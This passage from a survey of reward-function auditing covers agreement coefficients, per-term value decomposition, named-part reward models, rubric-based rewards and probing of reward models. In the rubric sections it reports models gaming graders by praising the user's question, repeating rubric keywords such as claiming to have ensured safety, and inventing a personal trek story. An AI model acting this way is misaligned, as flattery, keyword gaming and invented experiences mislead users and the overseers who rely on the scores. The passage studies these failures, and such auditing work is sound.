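P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete reversal.

Their example is a driving reward under which a safe arrival totals 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. This order looks right. A fourth option is a gamble that ends in a safe arrival 90% of the time and a crash 10% of the time. Its average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches theirs on five of the six pairs of options and differs on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

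Without the gamble, the coefficient would have been 1, so a fault can go unnoticed if the sample doesn't include a comparison that exposes it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking visibly different runs. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged in endless tasks, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

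Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning took part in a test of the coefficient. Each person saw an expert's ranking of 12 Hungry Thirsty trajectories, with video clips, and then repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions. When they saw only the functions, participants picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw each function's coefficient, they were right 93% of the time, and adding a plot of the two rankings raised this to 95%. Their average rating of the mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 with only the functions to 1.96 with the coefficient but no plot.

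All participants had the ranking, so the coefficient mainly saved them from working out its implications by hand. But the "expert" ranking came from the same measure of success that determined which answers were correct. A real expert's ranking would be less reliable and take time to produce.

Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one. In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set all eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags. Everyone saw how the current weights scored 15 pairs of video clips that an expert had judged, and six of the 11 also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Those six participants' rewards trained landers that reached the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

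The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but results varied greatly within each group. The standard error of 0.20 in the smaller group is possible only if one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues conclude that tuning by hand remains laborious, and then train reward models to maximise an approximation of the coefficient directly.

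The measure also works on learned rewards, which have no terms to read. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses it to compare rewards learned by five methods with the built-in rewards of three simulated movement tasks. The coefficients range from −0.01 to 0.88, and no method has the highest coefficient on all three tasks.

### One value estimate per term

A low coefficient shows that something is wrong with the total, but it doesn't show which term is responsible. Reward decomposition can help with this by tracing an agent's choice back to individual terms. Many agents choose by estimating Q(s, a), the return they can expect if they take action a in state s and then follow their policy. Because the reward is a sum of terms, so is this estimate:

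Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Each Q_c estimates the discounted sum of future reward from term c alone, with its weight included. The agent still chooses the action with the highest overall Q. These estimates predict future reward for the actions the agent rejected as well as the one it chose, whereas a training log records the reward each term has already contributed.

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a patch of ice and can go round it or straight across. Its reward has terms for progress, falls and energy.

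| Term | Q for going round | Q for going across | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 34 | 40 | −6 |
| Falls | −2 | −15 | +13 |
| Energy | −8 | −10 | +2 |
| Total | **24** | 15 | +9 |

The robot goes round. The differences show that it expects to make less progress but to fall less often and save a little energy. With three terms a reader can take this in at once, but with 20 she would want only the reasons that matter. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, define a minimal sufficient explanation for this purpose. It starts by adding up the disadvantages of the chosen action:

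d = sum of |Δ_c| over all terms with Δ_c < 0

where Δ_c is the difference for term c. Here d = 6. The explanation then takes the advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds d. Falls alone give 13, so the robot goes round because it expects fewer falls, and energy drops out of the explanation. If the difference for falls were only 5, the robot would still go round, but the explanation would need both advantages, since 5 + 2 = 7.

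Juozapaitis and colleagues also select enough disadvantages to show that every selected advantage is needed. They add up the selected advantages except the smallest, then add disadvantages from largest to smallest until their total exceeds that sum. In the table, falls is the only selected advantage, so the sum without it is 0, and the loss of progress alone exceeds that. The complete explanation is that fewer falls outweigh slower progress.

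The differences also show which terms are large but don't influence the choice. A bonus that is the same whichever option is chosen has a difference of 0, and potential-based shaping should too. If a shaping term has a clearly nonzero difference, it is either changing which behaviour is optimal under the reward or badly estimated.

When Juozapaitis and colleagues split the Lunar Lander reward into eight terms, the shaping terms dominated. In a typical state close to the landing pad, the agent fired its main engine because of the terms for speed and distance from the pad. The terms for a safe landing (100 points) and a crash (−100) hardly affected its choice, although their size would lead a reader to expect them to matter most near the ground.

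### Training the estimates so that they add up

The estimates explain an agent's choices only if all of them assume the same future behaviour. For each term, training should move the estimate towards

r_c + γ·Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is what the term has just paid, s′ is the next state, and a⁺ is the action with the highest total Q there. The total determines a⁺, so every term's estimate refers to what the agent will really do.

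An earlier method, designed to speed up learning, estimates the value of each reward term as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that term. Suppose an agent can turn left for gold worth 10 or right for treasure worth 15, and either choice ends the run. The gold estimate assumes a left turn and the treasure estimate assumes a right turn, so they add up to 25, although no policy can earn more than 15. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this error in a small grid game, where an agent trained by the earlier method stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The separate estimates showed that the agent expected to collect gold elsewhere and still come back for the treasure.

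Another option is to use the action that the agent takes next during training, as the SARSA algorithm does. The estimates are then consistent with each other, but they describe an agent that sometimes acts at random to explore. After training, the exploration stops, so the estimates can be wrong for the agent that people use.

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that with their own rule, every term's estimate converges to its correct value under the best policy. The proof assumes that the agent stores its estimates in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and uses suitable learning rates. It doesn't cover large neural networks, though a simple network came very close to the true values in the grid game.

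Estimating each reward term separately can also expose errors that don't show in the total. In Lunar Lander, the earlier method sometimes predicted large positive values for terms that can only subtract points. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimizer, which produced small positive errors early in training. Later updates amplified them. An auditor could check any penalty term for positive predictions in the same way.

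These methods compare the Q values of a short list of actions, while a walking robot chooses continuous commands for all its joints. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. Many robots learn this way, so the approach could apply to walking robots whose rewards have many terms, but only if the designers keep the terms separate during training. An auditor who receives only the finished policy can't recover the per-term estimates without further training.

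### Do the explanations help people?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested these explanations on 124 people with no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple war game and, at 14 points, predicted which object it would attack next. After the agent made each choice, one group saw bars showing its estimates for six reward terms, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. A second group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, all the participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

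People who saw both the bars and the saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither, but seeing only one of the two did not produce a significant improvement. Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who had seen the bars with everyone who hadn't, and those who had seen them did significantly better (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086). In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argue from tests on Atari games that saliency maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

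The explanations were less useful for predicting what the agent would do. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and accuracy depended mostly on the situation. At one decision, where the agent's own health determined its choice, everyone who saw only the bars guessed wrong. At three others, people given both explanations did worst and people given none did best. Some people in the group with both had tried to take account of everything on the screen. That group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The bars showed six terms, about a third as many as some robot rewards in use.

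In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared several ways of explaining a robot's reward to people and varied the number of terms in the reward. As the number of terms grew, participants understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload. Telling them the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information also increased the workload. The next best approach was to group related terms under broader headings, which reduced the workload for the more complex rewards.

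In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) analysed four measures of how well someone understands a reward and found that they reflected two underlying abilities. One is knowing which features the reward includes and how much they count, and the other is knowing what behaviour it leads to. This closely matches the difference between reading a specification and predicting what training on it will produce, and suggests that an auditor should test for both.

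### What gets harder as terms multiply

Grouping terms reduces the reader's work, but it also loses information. Suppose a robot crosses eight equally common types of ground, which earn 5, 5, 4, 4, −1, −1, −2 and −2 points. Naming the exact type takes 3 bits, since 2³ = 8. An explanation that divides them into good ground, averaging 4.5 points, and bad ground, averaging −1.5, takes 1 bit. A reader who uses those averages is off by 0.5 points each time.

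Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, have a program choose such groups by maximising

I(Y; Z) − β·I(X; Z)

where X stands for the original features, Z for the groups and Y for the reward. The first quantity is how many bits about the reward the groups preserve, and the second is how many bits about the features a reader has to take in. Raising β produces simpler explanations.

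A user study tested explanations of this kind in two tasks, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples. In both tasks, people reported a higher workload when the explanations were more complex, and knew less about the reward's features when the explanations had larger errors. Larger errors were also associated with poorer knowledge of the resulting behaviour in the grid task, but not in the colour task, where the explanations were harder to display. A grouping that is good in theory may still fail if people can't read the display.

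A different weakness of minimal sufficient explanations is that they depend on how the designer divided the reward. Suppose the delivery robot's designer replaces the fall term with separate terms for falling forwards, backwards and sideways, with differences of 5, 4 and 4. The total and the robot's choice stay the same, but no single advantage now outweighs the 6 points of lost progress, so the explanation needs two reasons instead of one. Merging terms can reduce the number of reasons needed, and can also hide a disadvantage inside a larger advantage. An auditor who compares explanations from two versions of a reward should therefore check whether the terms have changed.

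Researchers seem to have extended reward decomposition mainly by combining it with other methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 10 works that explain agents by the reward the agents expect and 16 that explain them by the states the agents expect to reach. Several of the 10 pair per-term values with another kind of explanation, as Anderson and colleagues did.

A more selective approach mentions only the term that needs attention. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people can teach a robot faster if they know what it doesn't yet understand about their aims. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot that has learned a reward from demonstrations names the feature it is unsure about before asking for more. The user study compares this with a robot that shows what it would currently do and leaves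 the person to work out what is wrong. Naming the uncertain feature could keep the person's task small even for a reward with many terms, provided that the robot can identify which terms it has learned badly.

### When a term's name is wrong

Per-term explanations show how much reward the agent expects from each term, and that estimate may be wrong. Even a correct estimate doesn't prove that the term measures what its name suggests.

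In Anderson and colleagues' game, the agent almost never attacked friendly forts, yet the bars showed that it wrongly expected heavy penalties for doing so, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned with SARSA, so its estimates included the random attacks on friends that it made while exploring. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed this overestimate, and all eight had seen the bars. The explanation was useful because it showed the agent's own mistaken estimate. A designer can also test such estimates by running the agent many times and recording the actual reward from each term.

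More accurate estimates of a reward term can't correct a misleading name. In Gymnasium's *Humanoid* task, one bug kept the contact penalty at zero. The penalty's estimate would have been close to zero in every state, which should make an auditor suspicious. Another bug gave the staying-up reward to fallen robots too. That reward's estimate would have appeared as a normal-looking bar labelled "staying up", and greater accuracy would have made the bar more convincing.

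Someone has to compare the term with what it is supposed to measure to catch this second kind of error, but they don't need a trained agent to do so. Muslimani and colleagues apply their coefficient to whole rewards, but the formula also works for a single term. A person could watch a dozen recorded runs, rank them by how well the robot stayed up, and compare that ranking with each run's total for the staying-up term. Some of the runs would have to show the robot lying on the ground, and a reward with 19 terms would need 19 rankings.

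## Experiments with language reward models built from named parts

A reward model learned from comparisons has no named terms for an auditor to check, so several groups have built language reward models from parts with names such as "correctness" and "safety". Their experiments give some evidence on whether the parts measure what they are named for.

### Nineteen scores and a gating network

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each answer 19 scores. They took an ordinary reward model of 8 billion parameters, kept those parameters fixed, and added a layer that predicts the scores from the model's internal state at the end of an answer. They trained the layer on ratings from eight datasets, covering qualities such as helpfulness, honesty, safety, verbosity and code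 readability. Each dataset rates only some of these qualities, so training ignores the missing ratings.

A second neural network, the gating network, reads the prompt but not the answer and produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores. Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count for a lot when a prompt could easily draw out a dangerous answer, and for little when the prompt is a maths problem.

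An invented example shows the effect. Two different prompts each receive a cautious answer and a thorough answer. For both prompts, the cautious answer scores 0.9 for safety, 0.5 for correctness and 0.4 for helpfulness, and the thorough answer scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Prompt | Safety weight | Correctness weight | Helpfulness weight | Cautious answer | Thorough answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
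| Mixing cleaning products | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.76** | 0.46 |
| An algebra problem | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.49 | **0.84** |
| Average of the two | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.63 | **0.65** |

An auditor who knew only the average weights would expect the thorough answer to win both times and would be wrong about the cleaning products. For any single prompt, the reward is a weighted sum that a person can read. But a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units turns each prompt into weights, so an auditor can only try many prompts and look at the weights that come out. The gating may also make the model's internals harder to study, since *reward-lens* (2026) found that ArmoRM's preferences formed at more variable depths than those of a single-score model.

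ArmoRM also has a weight that the gating network doesn't show. Most of the 19 scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues corrected each one:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

They chose each λ so that the corrected score was uncorrelated with the verbosity score on one reference dataset. If every λ were 0.5, the total would include −0.5 times the verbosity score for every prompt, even though all the gating weights are positive or zero. The correction holds only on average and for data like the reference set, so longer answers could still score higher on other kinds of prompt.

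Some names occur twice. Two of the datasets rate helpfulness, one with ratings from 200 people in the United States and the other with ratings from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues kept these as separate scores because the raters had followed different instructions. That seems right, but a reader then can't tell what a score measures from its name alone, and would have to add the two weights to see how much helpfulness counts.

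### Concept bottlenecks

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) criticises ArmoRM for its repeated concepts, its uneven labels, and individual scores whose accuracy nobody had tested. It proposes a concept bottleneck, a network that has to make its prediction through a small set of named scores. The network uses ten concepts, including correctness, coherence and safety. GPT-4o labelled all the data in the same way, by comparing pairs of answers on every concept. As in ArmoRM, a second network reads the prompt and sets the weights on the scores, but here the weights can be negative.

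Labelling ten concepts for every pair is expensive, so the model also estimates the uncertainty of each score. Laguna and colleagues used these estimates to choose which labels to collect next. Concept scores improved faster when they collected the labels they expected to be most informative than when they chose labels at random, but preference accuracy was about the same.

Laguna and colleagues generated the preference labels themselves, as a weighted sum of the concept labels, so the ten concepts were bound to be sufficient. This result therefore doesn't show that ten concepts can capture what people prefer. Testing the design on independent human choices would be much harder.

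They also warn about leakage, in which a named score carries information that doesn't belong to its concept. Their program trains the concept scores and the final prediction together. If length helps to predict the preferred answer, training could put information about length into the coherence score, and the weight on coherence would then partly be a weight on length. ArmoRM avoids this source of leakage because its scores were fixed before the gating network was trained. But all 19 scores still come from one internal state, which the original model had learned in order to predict overall preference. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains named scores and an overall score on one shared representation, and its theory assumes that these scores are positively correlated.

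### Rebuilding a reward from simple features

In both designs, a reader can see how much correctness counted but not how the network judged it. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried a reward that is readable nearly all the way down. For open-ended questions, it is

reward = (number of words / 100) × (share of three-word sequences that are distinct) × (relevance to the question)

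For questions with a definite answer, the reward omits the length factor and replaces relevance to the question with relevance to a reference answer. An existing text-matching network measures relevance, and GPT-4 sorted the questions into those with a definite answer and those without.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on this formula and on simpler versions of it. Every 500 steps, they compared the formula's score with the score from StarlingRM-34B, a large reward model that stood in for human judgement. The table shows the rank correlation between the two scores for two training datasets. It also shows how often the trained model's answers beat a benchmark's reference answers (for the first dataset) and how often each reward scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

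| Reward | Correlation during training | Win rate | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −0.66 and −0.58 | 16.9% | 52.2% |
| Length and repetition | 0.05 and 0.63 | 20.3% | 51.2% |
| Length, repetition and relevance | 0.86 and 0.86 | 23.2% | 45.4% |
| Full formula with question types | 0.99 and 0.97 | 23.4% | 59.5% |
| UltraRM-13B | | 28.0% | 70.6% |
| StarlingRM-34B | | 29.1% | 85.1% |

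Before this training, the win rate was 15.9%. The correlation of 0.99 compares average scores at about ten points in a single run, so it shows only that both averages rose together. It is therefore compatible with the formula's 59.5% accuracy at picking the better of two answers, where guessing would give 50%.

The simple formula had one clear advantage, which was that training against it didn't lower the model's score on a collection of other language tasks. On the second dataset, the formula raised the win rate from 23.2% to 37.2% and left that score at 34.9. Training against StarlingRM-34B raised the win rate to 44.0%, but the score on the other tasks fell to 17.3. Kim and Seo studied only general helpfulness, and they don't expect the same features to work for safety or reasoning.

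The formula may succeed partly because ordinary preference labels depend so much on form. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a program that looks only at surface form can reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. But simple measurements are poor substitutes for named qualities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the qualities people say they value with what they rewarded. The two were unrelated when text measurements were used to represent the qualities, but clearly related when other people's ratings were used.

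Whether a readable design loses accuracy seems to depend on how much of the model is made readable. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model it was built on. It gained most on reasoning and difficult chat questions, and lost 2.5 points on ordinary chat. It had also learned from more data, so the named scores may not explain the overall gain, but they evidently didn't reduce accuracy much. Kim and Seo's formula lost a lot of accuracy because simple features replaced the network's judgement as well as the final sum.

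### Written rules and rubrics

A written criterion is easier to read than either a network or a formula. Constitutional AI (2022) trained a model with feedback from another model that applied a fixed list of principles. In 2024, OpenAI's rule-based rewards combined written rules and used them directly as a reward for safe behaviour (Shan and Shao, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026). Newer methods often use a separate list of criteria, called a rubric, for every prompt.

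Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with 7.5 criteria per question on average. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then graded the answers. In the version with an explicit formula, the reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfalls", which concern likely mistakes, 0.9.

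One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. Two criteria are essential: using the right formula and recommending about 150 units. Three are important, one is optional, and one is a pitfall about the risks of correcting too fast. The weights add up to 5.3. Few readers would expect from the word "essential" that an answer with the wrong dose scores 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81 if it meets every other criterion, while an answer that gives only the correct formula and dose scores 2 / 5.3 = 0.38.

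The pitfall item is hard to interpret for a different reason. It describes a fault (the answer "does not mention the risks"), and the example gives it a weight of −1. But in the experiments, pitfalls had a positive weight, because Gunjal and colleagues meant to phrase them as things a good answer does. A grader that applied this item literally would add 0.9 when an answer left out the risks.

The most successful version dropped the formula and had the grader read the whole rubric, with its importance labels, and give the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights are easier to interpret, but found them brittle. With a single mark, an auditor can read every criterion and still not know how the grader balanced them.

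The importance labels made little difference, and the content of the criteria evidently mattered more. On 1,000 medical conversations held back for testing, a model trained with complete rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the labels raised this to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

In a related test, rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for a grader that gave marks without any criteria. The main comparisons used GPT-4o-mini for both training and evaluation, so some of the gains could come from learning what that grader scores highly. There was also a smaller gain on multiple-choice science questions, where this explanation doesn't apply.

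### More than 10,000 rubrics

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, report a system of more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both. They call it the largest they know of. Whether it is the largest depends on what counts as a rubric, since Gunjal and colleagues had one for each of their 40,000 questions, with 305,292 criteria in total.

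Some of this growth is justified. When Gunjal and colleagues used one generic list for every question, the list omitted what mattered in particular cases and produced worse models. Other rubrics are added to stop a model from exploiting existing ones. When Huang and colleagues noticed their model learning to do this, they examined the answers with suspiciously high scores and found that many praised the user's question or the answer itself. They added a rubric that sets the whole reward to zero when it detects either habit. Training then became more stable and could run for longer.

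Huang and colleagues found that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains, and that different kinds of rubrics could conflict. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered two instruction-following scores by about 6 points. So they trained in stages, and the final model's average on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. Their system can also let one criterion cancel the rest, limit the credit for any one quality, or make the value of one criterion depend on another.

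A readable rubric can still help someone foresee a problem. One of Huang and colleagues' rubrics rewards a plain, authentic narrative voice with concrete details, and penalises anything that sounds like AI. Asked when it had felt most alive, the trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The original model had said that it doesn't have personal experiences. The researchers present the new answer as an improvement in style, but none of the rubric's three criteria covers whether the story is true.

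Newer systems automate more of the process. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Ranasinghe, Pakin and O'Malley, derives rubrics from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model adds, splits and reweights criteria during training and consults a record of earlier changes. A core set of criteria stays fixed to keep the model from drifting too far. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-5 writes rubrics that have about 24 constraints each, usually with a five-level scale.

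### What a reader can still check

Reading all 305,292 criteria at ten seconds each would take about 850 hours, or 21 working weeks. Sampling is more practical. If 1% of the criteria had some fault, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty criterion. If only 1 in 10,000 did, the chance would be 3%.

A rare mistake in the rubric for one question probably does little damage. A flaw that the rubric-writing model repeats is more serious because it can affect thousands of rubrics, but an auditor is likely to find it by reading a sample. The auditor can also read the instructions given to that model. Lambert reproduces a set of instructions for writing 7 to 20 self-contained criteria, depending on how complex the question is.

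Leniency may be one such habit. *RUBAS* (2026) compared rubrics from three language models with a version that people had revised, using 200 training examples, and the revised version was generally stricter. But human authorship doesn't always change the outcome. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical test, human-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics that a language model wrote when given a reference answer and 32.0% for those it wrote without one.

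*PReMISE* (2026) offers a more systematic check. Three language models vote on whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, avoids contradictions, has a clear scope, and is concrete enough to judge from the answer. Another model then tries to write an answer that scores well while violating the criterion's purpose. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) mixes in plausible but irrelevant criteria to test whether the real ones can be distinguished from them. These methods can cover far more criteria than a person could, but the auditor has to trust the models doing the checking.

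### Whether the scores measure different things

When a language model grades several qualities, its assessment of one may affect its grade for another. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, give an example in which a model grading a summary for relevance wrote that the summary was disjointed, which is a matter of coherence.

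To measure this, they take texts to which people gave the same relevance score and divide them into two halves. In one half, the texts' other scores are close to their relevance score, and in the other half they are further away. After doing this for every relevance score, they compare the grader with people in each half:

CorrGap = | correlation where scores are similar − correlation where scores differ |

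A grader that judges only relevance should agree with people about equally well in both halves, so the gap should be near zero. If coherence influences its relevance scores, it will agree with them less where relevance and coherence diverge.

For factual consistency, general-purpose graders had gaps of 0.12 to 0.22, all statistically significant. A specialised method that splits a summary into small facts and checks each against the source had gaps of 0.05 to 0.06, none of them significant. Narrow questions therefore seem to leak less. Leakage appeared with most of the graders and tasks that Li and Chaturvedi tested. Deleting irrelevant remarks from a grader's written reasoning before it chose a score reduced the leakage.

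Adding an apparently harmless criterion to a rubric can also change how a model grades the existing criteria, even though nobody has edited them. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a grader's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria it grades at the same time, even when the answer being graded stays the same. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that more criteria create more opportunities for this interference.

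Grading each criterion separately removes this interaction, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate grading for its main results. However, it requires many more calls to the grader. Gunjal and colleagues generated 16 answers to each question during training, so grading 7.5 criteria separately takes 120 calls per question, compared with 16 for grading the whole rubric at once. Even with separate grading, an answer's coherence can still affect the grade a model gives it for relevance.

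People have the same weakness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how much an impression of one quality of an essay affected 12 language models' scores for other qualities. On one set of essays, the models' median was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. An earlier comparison in the same work used different essays for people and models and made the models look worse, so such figures depend heavily on how researchers calibrate them.

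Named scores can be strongly correlated and still measure different qualities. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, people's ratings of seven qualities were strongly correlated across models. After the researchers removed the overall impression that these ratings shared, people who cared more about a particular quality still gave relatively higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. Auditors of a reward model could apply the same test to its named scores.

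A grader can be consistent and still give wrong scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends comparing the grader's decisions with trusted labels and reporting, for each criterion, how often the grader wrongly passes or fails an answer. An auditor could use these error rates to identify which lines of a rubric to rewrite.

Those error rates may change as training changes the answers. Shan and Shao describe models that learn to repeat a rubric's keywords, for example by stating that they have ensured safety. To detect drift in a criterion's meaning, they propose regrading a fixed set of answers at intervals and checking whether the scores still correlate with the original ones. This can reveal a change in the grader, but if the grader stays the same, its scores for those answers will barely change, even if the model has learned to write new answers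 that score higher than they should. To detect that, an auditor would need to include recent answers and have people grade some of them.

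## Experiments that probe trained reward models for what they reward

Most reward models have no named parts and return only one number, so an auditor has to experiment to find out what raises it. In some experiments, the auditor only has to feed the model inputs and read the scores. Others require access to the model's parameters, and a few start from a language model trained on the reward and use it to infer what the reward model rewards.

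### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of an input affects a network's output. Michaud and colleagues made saliency maps for reward networks. For small grid games, they computed how much the reward would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. For Atari games, where single pixels matter little, they blurred one patch of the screen at a time and recorded how much the reward changed.

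Michaud and colleagues used the maps to find the faulty rule in the grid game, where the network gave a reward of 1 whenever no goal block was visible. The true reward depends on where the goal is in the picture before a move and whether the player covers that spot in the picture after it. The learned reward depended almost entirely on the second picture, so the network couldn't be comparing the two. The researchers guessed the network's rule and tested it on pictures they had made. With a second goal block on the grid, reaching the first one earned about 0 instead of 1, and with many goal blocks the reward was strongly negative.

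In the Atari game Breakout, the learned reward depended mostly on the ball, as it should, but in Seaquest it depended most on the score display. Seaquest updates the score as soon as the player earns a point, so a network can predict the reward from the change in the digits. Breakout updates the score one step later, which is too late for the network to use it to predict the reward.

When Michaud and colleagues hid the score, the learned reward became much noisier in Seaquest and didn't change in Breakout. Yet hiding the score reduced the true return of policies trained on these rewards by more in Breakout (37%, from 142 to 90) than in Seaquest (24%, from 712 to 540). This comparison is rough, because policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the score and the figures have no error ranges. Still, the maps were a poor guide to which policy would lose more return.

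Earlier interpretability research in reinforcement learning focused on policies, where a change in the output usually changes what the agent does. But rescaling all the rewards doesn't change behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can send the agent somewhere else even if the rewards barely change. Saliency maps treat all changes in output as equally important, so Michaud and colleagues suggest building new methods on distances like EPIC, which ignore changes that don't affect behaviour, such as rescaling.

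### Scoring every possible word

A language reward model can score any text as an answer, including text that nobody would write. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* tests ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, by having each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a prompt asking for the "greatest thing ever". Each vocabulary has roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including emoji and fragments of code. Because the search is exhaustive, it is certain to find the one-token answers that each model scores highest and lowest.

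Two of the models came from the same developer, one built on Google's Gemma 2 and the other on Meta's Llama 3.2. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and the Llama-based one favoured "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words about violence. The Llama-based model's were mostly pieces of code, but its second-lowest was "homosexuals", just below "jihadists". The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe answers that annotators rejected, and that the models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves.

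The researchers compared the reward models with people using 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between pairs of reward models and 0.29 between the models and the visitors. Ignoring ties, two reward models therefore put a random pair of topics in the same order about 78% of the time, and a model and the visitors did so about 65% of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The visitors placed "Black people" around 200th of more than 7,000 topics, while the models placed it 6,591st on average. The visitors aren't a representative sample and also saw pictures, but these differences seem too large for those factors to account for them.

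Scores also depended on how the prompt was worded. When it asked for the greatest thing, scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, this pattern reversed on average, though only half the models showed this clearly. The researchers point out that annotators normally say which answer is better, and that this may leave reward models less able to tell bad answers apart. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were.

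These experiments describe finished models but don't establish where their preferences came from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preferences came from the pretrained base models. They first confirmed, with 54 prompts, that Llama-based reward models favour words about individual achievement and Gemma-based ones favour words about relationships. They then trained their own reward models on both bases, with identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped changing.

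Reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more in these experiments. Another team's models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, though their training method may preserve more of the original model. The choice of starting model therefore acts somewhat like an unwritten reward term, which an auditor who read only the preference data would miss.

Token scoring reveals little about qualities that take more than one word to express, such as sound reasoning or a condescending tone. Covering every two-token answer would require more than 16 billion scores per prompt. A search method that tries promising substitutions found similar patterns in longer answers, but many of its high-scoring answers were ungrammatical strings that a trained chatbot would be unlikely to produce.

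### Changing one feature of an answer

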